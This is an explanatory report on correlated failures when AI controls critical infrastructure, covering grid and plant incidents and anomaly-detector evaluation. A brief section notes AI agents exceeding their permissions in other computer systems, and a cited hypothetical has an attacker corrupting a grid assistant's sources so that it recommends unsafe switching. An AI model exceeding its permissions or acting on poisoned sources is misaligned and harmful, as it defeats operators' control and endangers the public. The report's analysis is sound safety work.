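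Fast control also helps when an overload is building. Operators can reduce the load on a line by changing how lines connect at substations, which sends power along other paths. *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) notes that even a small test grid offers a very large number of such changes, so a person is unlikely to compare them all in the few minutes available.

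*AI-Driven Stabilization in Power Grids through Controlling Line Admittances* (2026) reports that an AI that adjusted how easily power flowed through individual lines cut frequency fluctuations after single-line faults by 53 percent on average. The AI also avoided acting on negligible disturbances, since every unnecessary action is another disturbance for neighbouring controllers.

### Controllers that react to one another

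Two controllers that each work well alone can fail together. Suppose two pumping stations feed the same water main, and the pressure is 10 units too low. Each controller learned to correct the whole error by itself. If both act at once, they raise the pressure by 20 and leave it 10 too high. Each then lowers it by 10, which leaves it 10 too low again, and the pressure swings back and forth indefinitely. With three such controllers the swings grow, from 10 too low to 20 too high to 40 too low.

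If n controllers each correct a fraction k of the error at the same time, then

new error = (1 − nk) × old error

If n controllers each correct a fraction k of the same error, the swings die out only if nk is less than 2. Three controllers that each correct a third of the error remove it in one step. Engineers already solve this problem in ordinary controllers by reducing each controller's response or putting one controller in charge. With learned controllers, the response may be harder to determine, and retraining one controller can change its response without any signal to the others.

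Generators on a power grid have a similar problem, because a fault near one generator also disturbs others that have strong electrical links to it. *Federated Physics-Grounded Reinforcement Learning for Distributed Stability Control in Smart Grids* (2026) designs AI controllers for ten generators. It argues that a controller that receives data only from its own generator misses the most important signal just when it needs to act. The design therefore uses the physics of the grid to choose which neighbours each controller communicates with. It also gives all ten controllers the same reward, so none benefits from passing a disturbance to another. Such a system would be harder to arrange between companies that compete and buy from different suppliers, and the extra communication links could themselves fail.

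Controllers can also affect each other through markets. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025), from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, describes AI agents that trade electricity on a smart grid. In its scenarios, the agents could copy each other and make prices volatile, or keep prices high without any explicit agreement. Agents of different types could also interact chaotically. The scenarios describe possible harms without estimating their likelihood.

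Reactions between controllers can also be stabilising. *Smart charging without rebound peaks* (2026) examines electric cars that charge when power is cheap. Most earlier simulations predicted a surge like the one from price-driven home heating, but 34 of the 38 studies the paper reviews assumed that the cars' own demand would not affect the price.

In the new simulation, which used 100 households and German data for 2025, the surge almost disappeared when prices responded to demand. Demand in a cheap hour raises the price, so some cars charge at another time. This failed when electric cars were concentrated in certain neighbourhoods, because a national price barely responds to a local overload. Feedback can therefore prevent a synchronised response only if the signal reflects the condition of the equipment at risk.

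### Operators who lose practice

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation can make the operator's job harder. Designers automate the tasks they understand and leave operators the rest, including emergencies the automation cannot manage. Taking over then requires more skill than operators needed before, but they have had less practice and know little about what the process has been doing.

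At Yokkaichi, for example, the AI has taken over adjusting the column's valves from the operators. If it fails during an unusual upset, an operator who has not controlled the column for months must quickly work out what the AI was doing and why.

Lack of practice was a problem in 2003 too, although no AI was involved. FirstEnergy's operators had learned on the job, had never experienced a major disturbance and had no simulator training for emergencies. They also shared little information, as one handled voltages in a room across the hall and they kept separate handwritten logs. Automation had not eroded their skills, which suggests that AI is only one of several reasons control room staff may be unprepared.

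Operators may also trust an AI too much. Thapa and colleagues describe a hypothetical scenario in which a grid operator's AI assistant recommends a plausible but unsafe switching action. The operator, tired of alarms and short of time, accepts it because it looks like normal procedure. Other tools then reuse the same wrong information, which delays the response. An attacker has corrupted the assistant's sources in this scenario, but an outdated manual could cause the same mistake. Thapa and colleagues do not measure how often operators accept bad advice.

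An assistant could also have helped the 2003 operators connect the clues they received. Different people took calls from a nuclear plant, neighbouring utilities and customers, and nobody put the information together for more than an hour. A program that collected the calls and compared them with data from other control centres might have shown that the trouble was on FirstEnergy's own lines. It would have been most useful if it had presented its evidence, since the operators had already dismissed several correct warnings.

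Companies can also preserve skills by having staff run the process by hand at regular intervals, though this reduces efficiency somewhat. The simulator that engineers build to train an AI controller could also train the people who may have to take over from it, and it can reproduce emergencies that would be too dangerous to stage in a real plant.

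## What does the record of real failures show?

Failures have hit many sites at once in recent years, but the best-documented cases had causes other than AI. As of December 2026, investigators had not traced any of the failures in this table to AI in a control role.

| Event | What went wrong first | How it spread | Most direct remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike update, July 2024 | A file needed a value that the software didn't supply | Common cause | Update a few machines first |
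| Iberian blackout, April 2025 | Grid voltage rose too fast to control | Cascade | Automatic voltage control |
| AWS outage, October 2025 | Two copies of a program interfered with each other | Common cause for customers, cascade inside AWS | Recheck each change just before making it |
| US ground stop, November 2026 | A new router flooded a network with messages | Cascade through a shared network | Limit the messages from any one site |
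| Data-centre disconnections, July 2024 and July 2026 | A brief disturbance on the grid | Synchronised response | Settings that tolerate brief disturbances |

These cases show how sites fail together without AI, which is the risk AI would have to reduce. They also help in judging whether AI could have prevented such failures.

### The CrowdStrike update

CrowdStrike's security software runs on its customers' computers and regularly receives small files that describe new methods of attack. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the company introduced a new type of file in February 2024 that had 21 fields to compare with activity on the computer, but the software supplied only 20 values. This did no harm for months because every file accepted anything in the 21st field, so the software never looked for the missing value.

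On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent out a file that required a specific value in the 21st field. The software read past the end of its list and crashed Windows. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* reported that more than 8 million Windows systems went into reboot loops. About 99 percent of the usual number of machines were not back online until 29 July.

The CrowdStrike outage was a common-cause failure, in which one faulty file triggered the same defect in every copy of the software. CrowdStrike had a program that checked each file before release, but it assumed that the software would supply 21 values when it supplied only 20, so it approved the faulty file. A supplier of AI controllers could make a similar mistake by testing a new model on the same simulator used to train it. If the simulator is wrong about how a pump behaves, the model can pass every test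 and still fail at every site.

CrowdStrike's product includes AI models, but the faulty file was separate from them. An AI tool that reviews code might have spotted the mismatch, but a simple count of the fields would have been enough. CrowdStrike's engineers wrote such a check on the day of the failure. The company also concluded that it should release such files in stages, which would have limited the damage even if nobody had found the defect.

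### The Iberian blackout

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. According to the trade site Digital Substation, Spain lost 25,638 megawatts of demand and took 16 hours to restore power, while Portugal lost 5,900 megawatts and took 12 hours. ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate. Its *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) describes the blackout as Europe's most severe in over 20 years and the first caused by excessive voltage.

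Voltage depends partly on reactive power, which moves back and forth between equipment without doing useful work. Lightly loaded lines produce it, which raises the voltage. Generators can absorb it, and so can large coils called shunt reactors.

Spain's grid could absorb less reactive power than it appeared to. Many wind and solar plants absorbed it in a fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage was, and some conventional power stations did not meet their requirements. Operators switched the shunt reactors by hand, and had disconnected some of them earlier, when oscillations on the grid had pulled the voltage down. Spanish and French operators' measures against the oscillations worked, but they also reduced the load on the lines, which raised the voltage again. By 12:32 only about 58 percent of the shunt reactor capacity was connected, and operators had no time to connect the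 rest.

The cascade then took less than half a minute:

- At 12:32:57, 355 megawatts of generation disconnected in Granada.
- At 12:33:16, another 727 megawatts disconnected in Badajoz.
- At 12:33:17, 928 megawatts disconnected across several provinces.
- At 12:33:19, the peninsula began to fall out of step with the rest of the European grid.
- At 12:33:21, the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnected.

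Each generator that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and more generators disconnected. Automatic emergency systems in both countries cut off customers as designed, but they could not stop a failure caused by high voltage. Cutting demand reduces the load on the lines, which can raise the voltage even more.

This was a cascade, but weaknesses common to many plants contributed to it. ENTSO-E found that many generators had protection settings that broke the rules or did not suit the grid's needs. Spain also allowed up to 435 kilovolts on its main network, compared with 420 in Portugal, which left little margin before protection systems disconnected generators.

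AI would have had its best chance to help before the cascade began. The voltage had been varying noticeably since 10:30, and a program that forecast it well could have advised operators to connect more reactors. But the forecast would have had to anticipate the effect of the operators' own measures against the oscillations. An AI trained only to prevent overloaded lines, like one that Papadopoulos and colleagues tested, might have judged the grid safe because its lines were lightly loaded. ENTSO-E's panel concluded that solutions were already technically feasible. For example, wind and solar plants can adjust their reactive power automatically as the voltage changes, without AI.

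### The AWS outage

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing power to other companies. On 19 and 20 October 2025, an outage of about 15 hours in its largest region, northern Virginia, disrupted thousands of sites and apps, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *How AWS deals with a major outage*.

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the disruption to the automation that updated a directory of network addresses. Other programs used the directory to find DynamoDB, a database that many AWS services rely on. The automation used one program to draw up lists of addresses and three copies of another to install them. The copies ran in separate zones so that if one failed, the others would keep running.

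That night one copy was unusually slow. Before it started, it checked that its list was newer than the one in use. By the time it installed the list, a faster copy had installed an even newer one, which the old list replaced. The faster copy was deleting old lists and deleted this one too, leaving DynamoDB without any address. The automation could not repair the directory, so engineers repaired it by hand.

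All three copies were working, but they failed because they acted on the same directory without checking each other's latest changes, much like two pumping stations that both correct the same pressure.

Engineers restored the directory after 2 hours and 37 minutes, but by then the system that manages AWS's physical servers had lost contact with many of them. When DynamoDB came back, so many servers tried to reconnect at once that their attempts timed out and rejoined the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this, and engineers took about three hours to clear the backlog. Delays in setting up network connections then made healthy machines fail their automatic health checks. The automation took some of them out of service, which increased the load on the rest.

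AI could probably have shortened the outage. Engineers took 50 minutes to identify the directory as the source, and a faster diagnosis would also have left fewer servers to reconnect. But a diagnostic AI that depended on DynamoDB could have failed at the same time. AWS customers could not open support cases until 2:40 a.m., nearly three hours after the outage began.

The software at fault was ordinary automation, but AWS's remedies would also suit an AI controller. The company switched off the address automation worldwide until it could add protections against wrong lists. It also decided to limit how much capacity a single load balancer, which spreads traffic across machines, can remove when health checks fail, a limit that works even if nobody has foreseen the cause of the mistake.

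### The US ground stop of November 2026

On 13 November 2026, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) halted departures across the United States for almost five hours. Radar and communications had become unreliable at 17 of the 22 regional centres that direct high-altitude flights. About 3,500 aircraft were in the air at the time, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA investigates network failure that grounded flights nationwide*, and controllers brought them down safely with the systems that still worked. Airlines cancelled more than 18,000 flights over three days, according to The Straits Times' *L3Harris refuses to turn over logs from November ground stop issue*.

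The trouble started at a small communications site in El Dorado, Arkansas, where the contractor L3Harris was replacing copper lines with optical fibre. Soon after a technician turned on a new router there, it began sending about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, which overwhelmed the network's older equipment. The Los Angeles Times' *FAA leader faces Congress* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that controllers had problems with both their primary and backup lines. A router that L3Harris had installed in Texas a few weeks earlier also malfunctioned.

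The companies and the government disagree about the cause:

- L3Harris blames an incompatibility between two types of router.
- Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy blames the way L3Harris configured and placed the router, which he described as sound.
- FAA chief Bryan Bedford told Congress that a fault in the main fibre line had interfered with the installation, and that the technician went ahead anyway. The resulting traffic on a backup line overwhelmed parts of the network.
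- Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which makes the router, believes that it worked as the installer had configured it.

On 2 December Duffy asked his department's inspector general to investigate, according to MeriTalk's *Duffy Seeks Probe of FAA Contractor After Nationwide Ground Stop*. NDTV Profit's *One Router, Over 9,000 Canceled Flights* reported that officials had found no evidence of a cyberattack or AI involvement.

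In this cascading failure, one router overloaded equipment elsewhere. A fault in Arkansas could affect all the centres because they shared a network. Their backup lines protected them less than a second, separate network would have.

Better monitoring might have shortened the disruption. Duffy said L3Harris had monitored the network inadequately. AI would probably have detected such a large flood of messages, but so would a program that counted them. It was harder to stop the flood without cutting off radar data that controllers needed. L3Harris eventually blocked traffic from the two suspect sites, and technicians turned off a broadcasting function on about 60 similar routers. A fixed limit on the traffic from each site could have contained the problem sooner.

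AI could also have helped before the flood started. A technician had already tried and failed to install the same router on 21 October. A program that read maintenance records could have flagged the second attempt as risky and suggested doing it at night, when fewer aircraft were in the air.

### Data centres that disconnect together

The data centres that train and run AI also use a large and growing amount of electricity from the grid. They can destabilise it by disconnecting all at once. Power stations then produce more than customers are using, and both frequency and voltage can rise.

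In July 2024, 60 data centres in the United States disconnected together, removing about 1,500 megawatts of load from the grid, according to ServerNews (2026), a Russian technology site. A larger loss followed on 22 July 2026, after equipment failed on a high-voltage line in northern Virginia. Protective equipment cleared the fault correctly, but about 3,800 megawatts of data-centre load disconnected anyway. Marcellus Drilling News' *PJM* (2026) reported that this was the largest such loss in the history of PJM, the regional grid operator. McLaughlin's *Massive disconnect of power roiled largest US electric grid* (2026) reported that sensors detected voltage disturbances as far away as Chicago.

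The local utility, Dominion Energy, stressed that it had not disconnected anyone. *Data Center Alley Crisis Averted, But Sends A Huge Warning*, from The Energy News Beat, quotes its statement that the data centres' own control systems had moved them to backup power. The data centres responded in sync, as some of the solar inverters did in the Blue Cut fire, but with about three times as much power. Switching to backup power made sense for each data centre individually. Operators stabilised the grid within minutes, and there was no blackout.

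In May 2026 the reliability body NERC issued a level 3 alert, its highest, about data centres and other large computing sites. SAN's *Officials issue their highest alert yet on data centers’ electricity demand* reports that NERC assessed 33,282 megawatts of operating data centres, and that grid models could not predict how 77 percent of that load would behave in a disturbance. Grid operators can't keep the right reserves ready if they don't know which customers will disconnect.

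On 16 July 2026, six days before the Virginia event, the federal energy regulator FERC ordered NERC to file new mandatory reliability standards for such loads by the end of the year. NERC must also start registering the companies responsible for these loads, according to the National Law Review's *FERC Directs NERC To File Reliability Standards That Apply To Data Centers* (2026). Patel's *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (2026) reports that NERC and PJM sent FERC separate proposals in November.

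The October draft of NERC's standards covered computing loads of at least 50 megawatts that connect at 100 kilovolts or more (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). That threshold may miss part of the problem, since the 60 data centres in the 2024 event dropped an average of 25 megawatts each. Some may have been using more power than they dropped, but many smaller sites with similar settings could still cause a large loss together.

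AI could help grid operators by learning from past disturbances how each data centre tends to react, but it would be simpler and more reliable for owners to disclose their settings and change any that make their data centres disconnect too readily. These events are evidence that the growth of AI can strain a grid, but they provide no evidence about AI as a controller.

### AI incidents outside industrial control

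AI agents have exceeded their permissions in other kinds of computer systems. Those incidents are a reason to limit what an agent can do in a plant, but an agent with broad access to software and websites is very different from a controller that can only move two valves within fixed limits. Intruders have also used AI against a Mexican water utility, but that case has little bearing on whether a utility's own AI would make its sites fail together.

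### How much does the lack of cases prove?

A quiet record can rule out only failures that are fairly common. If a system has a probability p of failing in any year, the chance of n years without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual upper limit is the value of p at which such a quiet record would have only a 5 percent chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The FAA's routers show how weak this evidence can be. L3Harris had installed the same type of device at least 68 times without trouble. By this rule, those installations ruled out only failure rates above about one in 23. A technician who had seen 68 successes could reasonably have expected a much lower rate.

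The rule requires n independent cases, but plants that share a model provide far fewer than there are plants. The table gives the limits for some hypothetical examples after four years without a failure.

| What ran without a failure | Independent system-years | Highest rate compatible with the record |
|---|---|---|
| One plant | 4 | 0.75 a year |
| 100 plants with separately built controllers | 400 | 0.0075 a year for each plant |
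| One model shared by 100 plants across a country | 4 | 0.75 a year for a failure of the shared model |
| 20 countries, each with its own model | 80 | 0.04 a year for each country |

When plants share a model, adding more of them gives engineers more evidence about everyday faults at each site but almost none about a fault that strikes every site at once. They would need 300 years without such a fault to show that it happens less than once a century. They can learn faster from tests, since a simulator can run thousands of emergencies in a day, but only about emergencies that the simulator represents correctly.

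The twenty countries in the last row don't solve the problem either, because a limit of 0.04 failures a year for each country still allows a national failure somewhere in the group in more than half of all years. If the countries' models came from the same supplier, 80 system-years would overstate the amount of independent evidence.

The real record is probably shorter than four years for the failures that matter most. ENEOS Materials formally adopted its AI controller in 2023, and the controller at Fadhili uses a different trained model. A shared AI controller can fail across a region only where many sites depend on it, and no published count shows how many such groups of sites exist. Adoption is also growing, so a past with few or no such failures is a poor guide to the risk once more sites share a model.

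AI is unlikely to have caused a national blackout without anyone noticing its role, because large failures attract thorough investigations, such as ENTSO-E's. Smaller failures are much easier to miss. After the Blue Cut fire, grid operators found more solar losses once they knew what to look for, and an AI error at several waterworks could likewise appear in the logs as a few unrelated faults. Investigators may also lack access to the evidence. Duffy complained that he could not get the logs of the November failure because L3Harris owned them, although the company said it had given the FAA full access. Near misses would be the most useful evidence about shared AI failures, because they should be much more common than disasters.

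Research on the subject is thin too. Thapa and colleagues, from Australia's national science agency CSIRO, reviewed 226 sources on AI and the security of critical infrastructure. Only 23 dealt with failures that spread from one system to another, compared with 157 on new capabilities for attack and defence. The researchers call the evidence on these failures comparatively sparse and attribute this to how hard they are to observe. They also warn that the counts measure how much has been published, not how often incidents happen. Their review included safety failures only if they also involved security, so it would have left out an ordinary accident in which a badly trained model stopped several plants.

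The research firm Gartner forecasts that AI will cause a national infrastructure shutdown by 2028. Gartner has published no statistics to support this, so the forecast is best treated as its analysts' judgement. The absence of such a shutdown so far doesn't refute it. An even chance of one somewhere in the world within two years implies about 0.35 shutdowns a year, and at that rate three years without one would still happen about 35 percent of the time. The record is also compatible with a rate close to zero.

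People could also disagree about whether the prediction had come true. ENTSO-E found that the Iberian blackout had many interacting causes and no single root cause. If one of those causes had been a poor AI forecast, some people would have blamed AI, while others would have blamed the generators' settings or the reactors that operators had to switch by hand.

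## How well can AI detect failures before they spread?

In Ohio in 2003 and in Spain in 2025, there were warning signs an hour or more before the grid collapsed, but operators did not realise in time how serious they were. Anomaly detection programs, which flag measurements that depart from a learned or modelled picture of normal operation, could help in such cases. They find many single faults, but they also raise many false alarms, and researchers have often scored them too generously. The usual tests cover one system at a time, so they provide little evidence of how well the programs detect failures that affect several sites.

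### From a normal reading to an alarm

Most detectors follow the same five steps:

1. The program learns from past data what normal operation looks like.
2. It calculates what each new reading should be. A forecasting model predicts the reading from earlier ones. A reconstruction model compresses a group of readings and then tries to restore them, which works badly for patterns it has not learned.
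3. It measures the error, which is the gap between the expected and the actual reading.
4. It adds up the errors over time, so that small errors in the same direction build up while random ones largely cancel.
5. It raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold.

Suppose a pump fills a water tank, starting when the level sensor shows 2 metres and stopping when it shows 4. The tank overflows at 4.5 metres. At night, when the town uses little water, an hour of pumping raises the level by 50 centimetres. Then the sensor starts to fail, showing 99 percent of the true level after one day, 98 percent after two days, and so on.

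The detector has been trained to predict a rise of 50 centimetres an hour, with a typical error of 2 centimetres. On the first night the sensor shows a rise of 49.5 centimetres, which looks normal. If the detector reacted only to a single shortfall of 6 centimetres, three times its typical error, it would not raise an alarm until the twelfth night. That night the pump would run until the water reached 4.55 metres, and the tank would overflow.

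A running total gives an earlier warning. Each night the detector subtracts 1 centimetre from the shortfall to allow for ordinary variation, then adds the result to a total that can't fall below zero. It raises an alarm when the total passes 10 centimetres. The table leaves out random variation.

| Night | Shortfall in the measured rise (cm) | Running total (cm) | True level when the pump stops (m) |
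|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 0 | 4.08 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 4.17 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 4.26 |
| 8 | 4.0 | 10.5 (alarm) | 4.35 |
| 12 | 6.0 | 27.5 | 4.55 (overflow) |

The alarm now comes on the eighth night, four days before the overflow. If ordinary errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the earlier warning doesn't add false alarms, since either method raises one about every two or three years. Quality engineers used running totals like this long before machine learning. AI can improve the estimate of the normal rise, for example by allowing for the weather or a public holiday.

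The alarm doesn't identify the cause, because a worn pump, a leak or extra demand would also slow the rise. Checking the measurements against a physical law can narrow down the cause. In a tank with a floor of 400 square metres, a rise of 50 centimetres takes 200 cubic metres of water. If the flow meters show 220 cubic metres entering and 20 leaving in an hour, but the level sensor shows a rise of only 46 centimetres, then the sensor or a meter is wrong, or the tank leaks. A worn pump would deliver less water, but the three measurements would still agree.

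### How many of the alarms are real?

A detector that checks a process once a minute makes 525,600 checks a year. If it wrongly raises an alarm on 0.1 percent of them, staff get about 526 false alarms a year. If there are two real events a year and the detector catches 90 percent of them, only about one alarm in 300 is real.

| False-alarm rate per check | False alarms a year | Share of alarms that are real |
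|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5,256 | 1 in 2,900 |
| 0.1% | 526 | 1 in 290 |
| 0.01% | 53 | 1 in 30 |
| 0.001% | 5 | 1 in 4 |
| 0.0001% | 0.5 | 3 in 4 |

The table assumes 90 percent detection throughout, but in practice a detector with a stricter threshold also misses more real events. A single detector with 526 false alarms a year, or about ten a week, is tolerable. A plant with 100 such detectors would get a false alarm every ten minutes.

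Requiring three abnormal checks in a row would remove nearly all false alarms if errors in successive minutes were independent. They usually aren't, because a storm that disturbs one reading also disturbs the next. The rule also delays every real alarm by two minutes.

The same arithmetic can make a detector look much better in a test than it would in a plant. Wen and Chen (2026), in *Do Time-Series Foundation Models Pay Off for Industrial Monitoring?*, tested detectors on simulated jet engines that ran until they failed. About 78 percent of one small neural network's alarms were correct. But about 17 percent of the test data came from engines within 30 operating cycles of failure, and the network raised alarms on about 5 percent of the healthy data. If only one reading in 1,000 came from a failing engine, less than 2 percent of the network's alarms would be correct. The false alarms resulted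 from the alarm threshold, which Wen and Chen had set at the level that 5 percent of the training data exceeded. A plant would need a much stricter threshold.

### Recognising a failure at many sites

Data from several sites can reveal a shared fault sooner than data from one. Suppose twenty water works have tanks like the one above, and all their level sensors have the same defect. The random errors partly cancel across the works, so the average of the twenty errors typically varies by only 0.45 centimetres (2 divided by the square root of 20). A 1.3-centimetre shortfall in that average is as unusual as a 6-centimetre shortfall at one works. The average shortfall would pass 1.3 centimetres around the third night, five days before the running total at any single works would raise an alarm.

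Comparing works also helps detect sudden faults. If each of 20 works has a false-alarm rate of 1 percent a minute, its alarms are useless on their own. But if the false alarms are independent, five or more works will raise one in the same minute only about 0.7 times a year. A regional centre could therefore watch for simultaneous alarms, which would let each works use a more sensitive threshold than it could tolerate alone.

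The false alarms may not be independent, though. A heatwave or a sudden change in people's habits, such as the one Covid-19 restrictions caused, can make normal operation look abnormal at every plant on the same day. If the plants all use the same detector, it will probably make the same mistake at each of them.

A detection program must also compare each site with its own normal behaviour, not just with other sites. If one of twenty similar sites behaves differently from the rest, its equipment is probably at fault, but a defect that affects all twenty in the same way won't make any of them stand out. Physical laws provide another reference that a shared defect can't change, since water entering a tank must either leave it or raise the level at every site.

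On a power grid, the comparison also needs precise timing. A control centre that polls each station once a minute can't determine the order of events in a cascade as fast as the one in Spain. Phasor measurement units record voltage and current many times a second and stamp each measurement with satellite time. These measurements, called synchrophasors, let a computer compare distant points at the same instant.

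PSRC's *Practical Applications of Artificial Intelligence / Machine Learning in Power System Protection* (2023), from a committee of the engineering association IEEE, describes a system that uses synchrophasors and machine learning to warn of voltage instability. The system estimates how much more demand the grid could carry before its voltage became unstable. The engineers tested it on a standard test grid with 14 connection points, and PSRC lists it as an emerging application.

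Somebody has to collect the data from all the sites. Grid operators already do this for power lines and large generators, but competing companies may not want to share detailed plant data. A supplier with many customers may already receive data from all of them, although it might be slow to announce a defect in its own product.

### Testbeds and misleading scores

Researchers often test detectors on data from SWaT (Secure Water Treatment), a research plant with 51 data channels. The data cover seven days of normal operation and four days in which researchers deliberately disturbed the plant. WADI, a related testbed, represents a water distribution network. HAI, a South Korean testbed, links real boiler, turbine and water equipment to a simulated power station, so a disturbance in one process can affect another. Each dataset comes from one facility, so none can show whether a detector would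 recognise the same fault at several sites.

The choice of data can change a detector's score. *Position* (2024), a critique of anomaly detection research, lists two versions of the WADI data. In one, 9.5 percent of the test readings count as abnormal, and in the other, 5.3 percent. Both rates are far higher than they would be in a well-run plant.

Researchers usually report an F1 score between 0 and 1, which combines precision (the share of flagged readings that are abnormal) with recall (the share of abnormal readings that the detector flags). For years, most of them first applied point adjustment, which counts every reading in an abnormal period as detected if the detector flagged any of them.

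Point adjustment rewards guessing because it credits a program with every reading in a fault if the program flags any one of them. Suppose a fault lasts two hours, with one reading a minute. A program that flags 1 percent of readings at random has a 70 percent chance of flagging at least one of the 120. *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-series Anomaly Detection* (2021) tested random scores on the water testbeds. With point adjustment, they reached an F1 of 0.969 on SWaT and 0.965 on WADI, higher than any of seven published detectors. Without it, their F1 scores were 0.216 and 0.109.

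The practical argument for point adjustment, made in *Anomaly Detection for Multivariate Time Series on Large-scale Fluid Handling Plant* (2022), is that a plant needs to know whether a detector found a fault, not how many readings it flagged during it. But operators also need to know how often the detector raises false alarms. Point adjustment hides this, because the extra credit for long faults makes the false alarms look few in proportion. *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) notes that it also gives no credit for early detection, so an alarm in the last minute of a fault counts as much as one in the first. *Evaluation Strategy of Time-series Anomaly Detection with Decay Function* (2023) proposes a rule meant to reward quick detection without false alarms.

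Researchers have since developed better scores, and Lyu (2026), in *Did We Actually Fix It?*, tested whether random guessing could still do well on them. Lyu used 250 data series from a public archive. On every new score, a single random attempt scored at least 90 percent as high as the best real detector on at most 11 percent of the series. But researchers often run a program many times and report only the best result. With the popular affiliation-F1 score, the best of three random attempts reached that level on a quarter of the series, and the best of 41 did so on 98 percent. With scores based on precision and recall, the best of 41 did so on at most 14 percent.

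Point adjustment is still in use. *Detecting the Undetectable* (July 2026) reports point-adjusted results alongside others and acknowledges that they can overestimate performance. Many published scores also use the threshold that gives the best result on the test data, which a plant cannot do because it has to choose its threshold before the fault happens.

### Simple methods and foundation models

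Complex AI models often do no better than simple statistics. Some of the tests were too easy to show a difference. *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed* (2020) found that a single line of code could solve 316 of the 367 data series in a widely used Yahoo benchmark.

*The Elephant in the Room* (Liu and Paparrizos, 2024) introduced a more careful benchmark, TSB-AD, built from 1,070 checked series, and compared 40 detectors on it. On data from a single sensor, the best was a version of principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the few patterns that account for most of the normal data and flags readings that don't fit them. Small neural networks did well on data from several sensors and generally beat more elaborate ones.

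*Fault Detection in Solar Thermal Systems using Probabilistic Reconstructions* (2025) also reports that simple methods consistently beat complex ones once researchers correct the scoring and leave out the worst benchmarks. *Strong Linear Baselines Strike Back* (2026) makes a similar case for linear models and suggests focusing complex models on the kinds of anomaly that need them.

Time-series foundation models are large models trained on many kinds of data, such as sales, weather and electricity use. A plant could use one without training it on the plant's own records, which would save a lot of work. *Time Series Foundational Models* (December 2024) found that these models forecast well but were worse at detecting anomalies than statistical methods and ordinary neural networks.

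In *Exploring Zero-Shot Foundation Models for Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection*, Uray, Messineo and colleagues (2026) used Google's TimesFM to predict each channel of the SWaT data from its previous 100 readings. The prediction error rose sharply when a disturbance began, but once all 100 readings came from the disturbed period, TimesFM predicted the abnormal behaviour accurately and the error fell almost to zero. When they instead passed TimesFM's internal representations to a standard outlier detector, the F1 score was 0.480, compared with 0.833 for PCA and 0.218 for random guessing. PCA did better because its model of normal operation, learned from seven days of training data, stayed fixed.

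The failing level sensor would cause the same problem. A model that predicts each reading from the last few would miss the fault, because the sensor loses only 1 percent a day. Foundation models are better at detecting sudden changes. In Liu and Paparrizos's tests, TimesFM came first and another foundation model third at finding single abnormal points, while simple statistical methods were best at finding long abnormal periods.

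Wen and Chen compared foundation models with small models trained on a machine's own normal data. They measured how often a detector scores an abnormal item higher than a normal one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. On the simulated engines, the small neural network scored 0.96, an older statistical method 0.95 and the foundation model MOMENT 0.73. The small network was about 10,000 times smaller than MOMENT, so it could probably run on a modest computer inside the plant.

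Wen and Chen also added artificial faults to the electricity readings of 12 buildings. All the models found sudden spikes and drops fairly easily but were poor at finding a meter that had stuck at one value. A simple rule could catch many such faults, such as one that raises an alarm if the level in a tank doesn't change while the pump is running.

Larger models are still improving. Li, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *HieraNTP*, reported in November that their detector beat the previous best on the TSB-AD benchmark by 12.0 percent on single-sensor data and 15.5 percent on multi-sensor data. Its scores were still well below the maximum of 1, at about 0.66 and 0.50. On another benchmark, second place overall went to k-means, a decades-old method that sorts data into groups and flags whatever is far from all of them.

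The new detector would need changes before a plant could use it for live alarms. It learns from examples of past anomalies, and most plants have few records of serious faults. It also judges each moment using later readings, which are available in past data but not during live monitoring. Li and colleagues showed that keeping several kinds of prediction error separate gives better results than combining them into one number too early, and live detectors could use the same idea.

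### Results from real equipment

Tests on real equipment are harder to interpret than benchmark scores. In Wen and Chen's study, the detectors also learned from recordings of normal pumps, then had to identify faulty pumps by sound over factory noise. The best method scored 0.69 and MOMENT scored 0.55. The pump and engine tests differ too much to compare directly, but the pump result is probably closer to what maintenance staff could expect from a quick installation.

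A score of 0.69 could still be useful for maintenance. Wear often develops over days or weeks, so staff can inspect the equipment at a convenient time after an alarm, and a false alarm takes up about an hour of their time. The same detector would be far too weak to trigger a shutdown. Predictive maintenance can also reduce shared failures if a company that finds a worn part at one site checks the same part at its other sites. If each site only repairs its own equipment, everyday failures become rarer but a shared defect can remain.

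PSRC's October 2023 review lists two existing uses of AI in protecting power grids, both narrow. One is a neural network that detects whether an electric arc on a power line has gone out after protective equipment disconnects one of the line's conductors, because reconnecting the conductor too early fails. The other helps engineers choose settings for protective relays.

The review also describes a classifier for finding relays that operate when they shouldn't. Its developers trained it on 3,495 simulated events of seven types and tested it on 81 real ones. The real events covered only two of the seven types, so the classifier's accuracy on the other five depended on how realistic the simulations were.

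Grid operators report less success than suppliers do. PJM's storm alerts, for example, gave staff no guidance. Honeywell's assistant at Ruwais reportedly predicted alarms early, but a plant manager would also need to know how many alarms it missed and how many of its predicted alarms never occurred. In the clearest success from grid records, engineers found other solar losses like the Blue Cut one by searching for a known pattern, without needing AI. A detector could run such a search on every new record.

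### When normal behaviour changes

A detector gets less accurate when the process changes, even if nothing is wrong. If a new pump fills the tank faster, or a new housing estate uses more water at night, the detector's model of normal operation is out of date. This model drift can cause many false alarms, or hide a real fault if the change offsets the fault's effect on the readings. *A Survey of Post-Training in Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) lists telling real anomalies from such changes as one of the main challenges for detectors built on time series foundation models.

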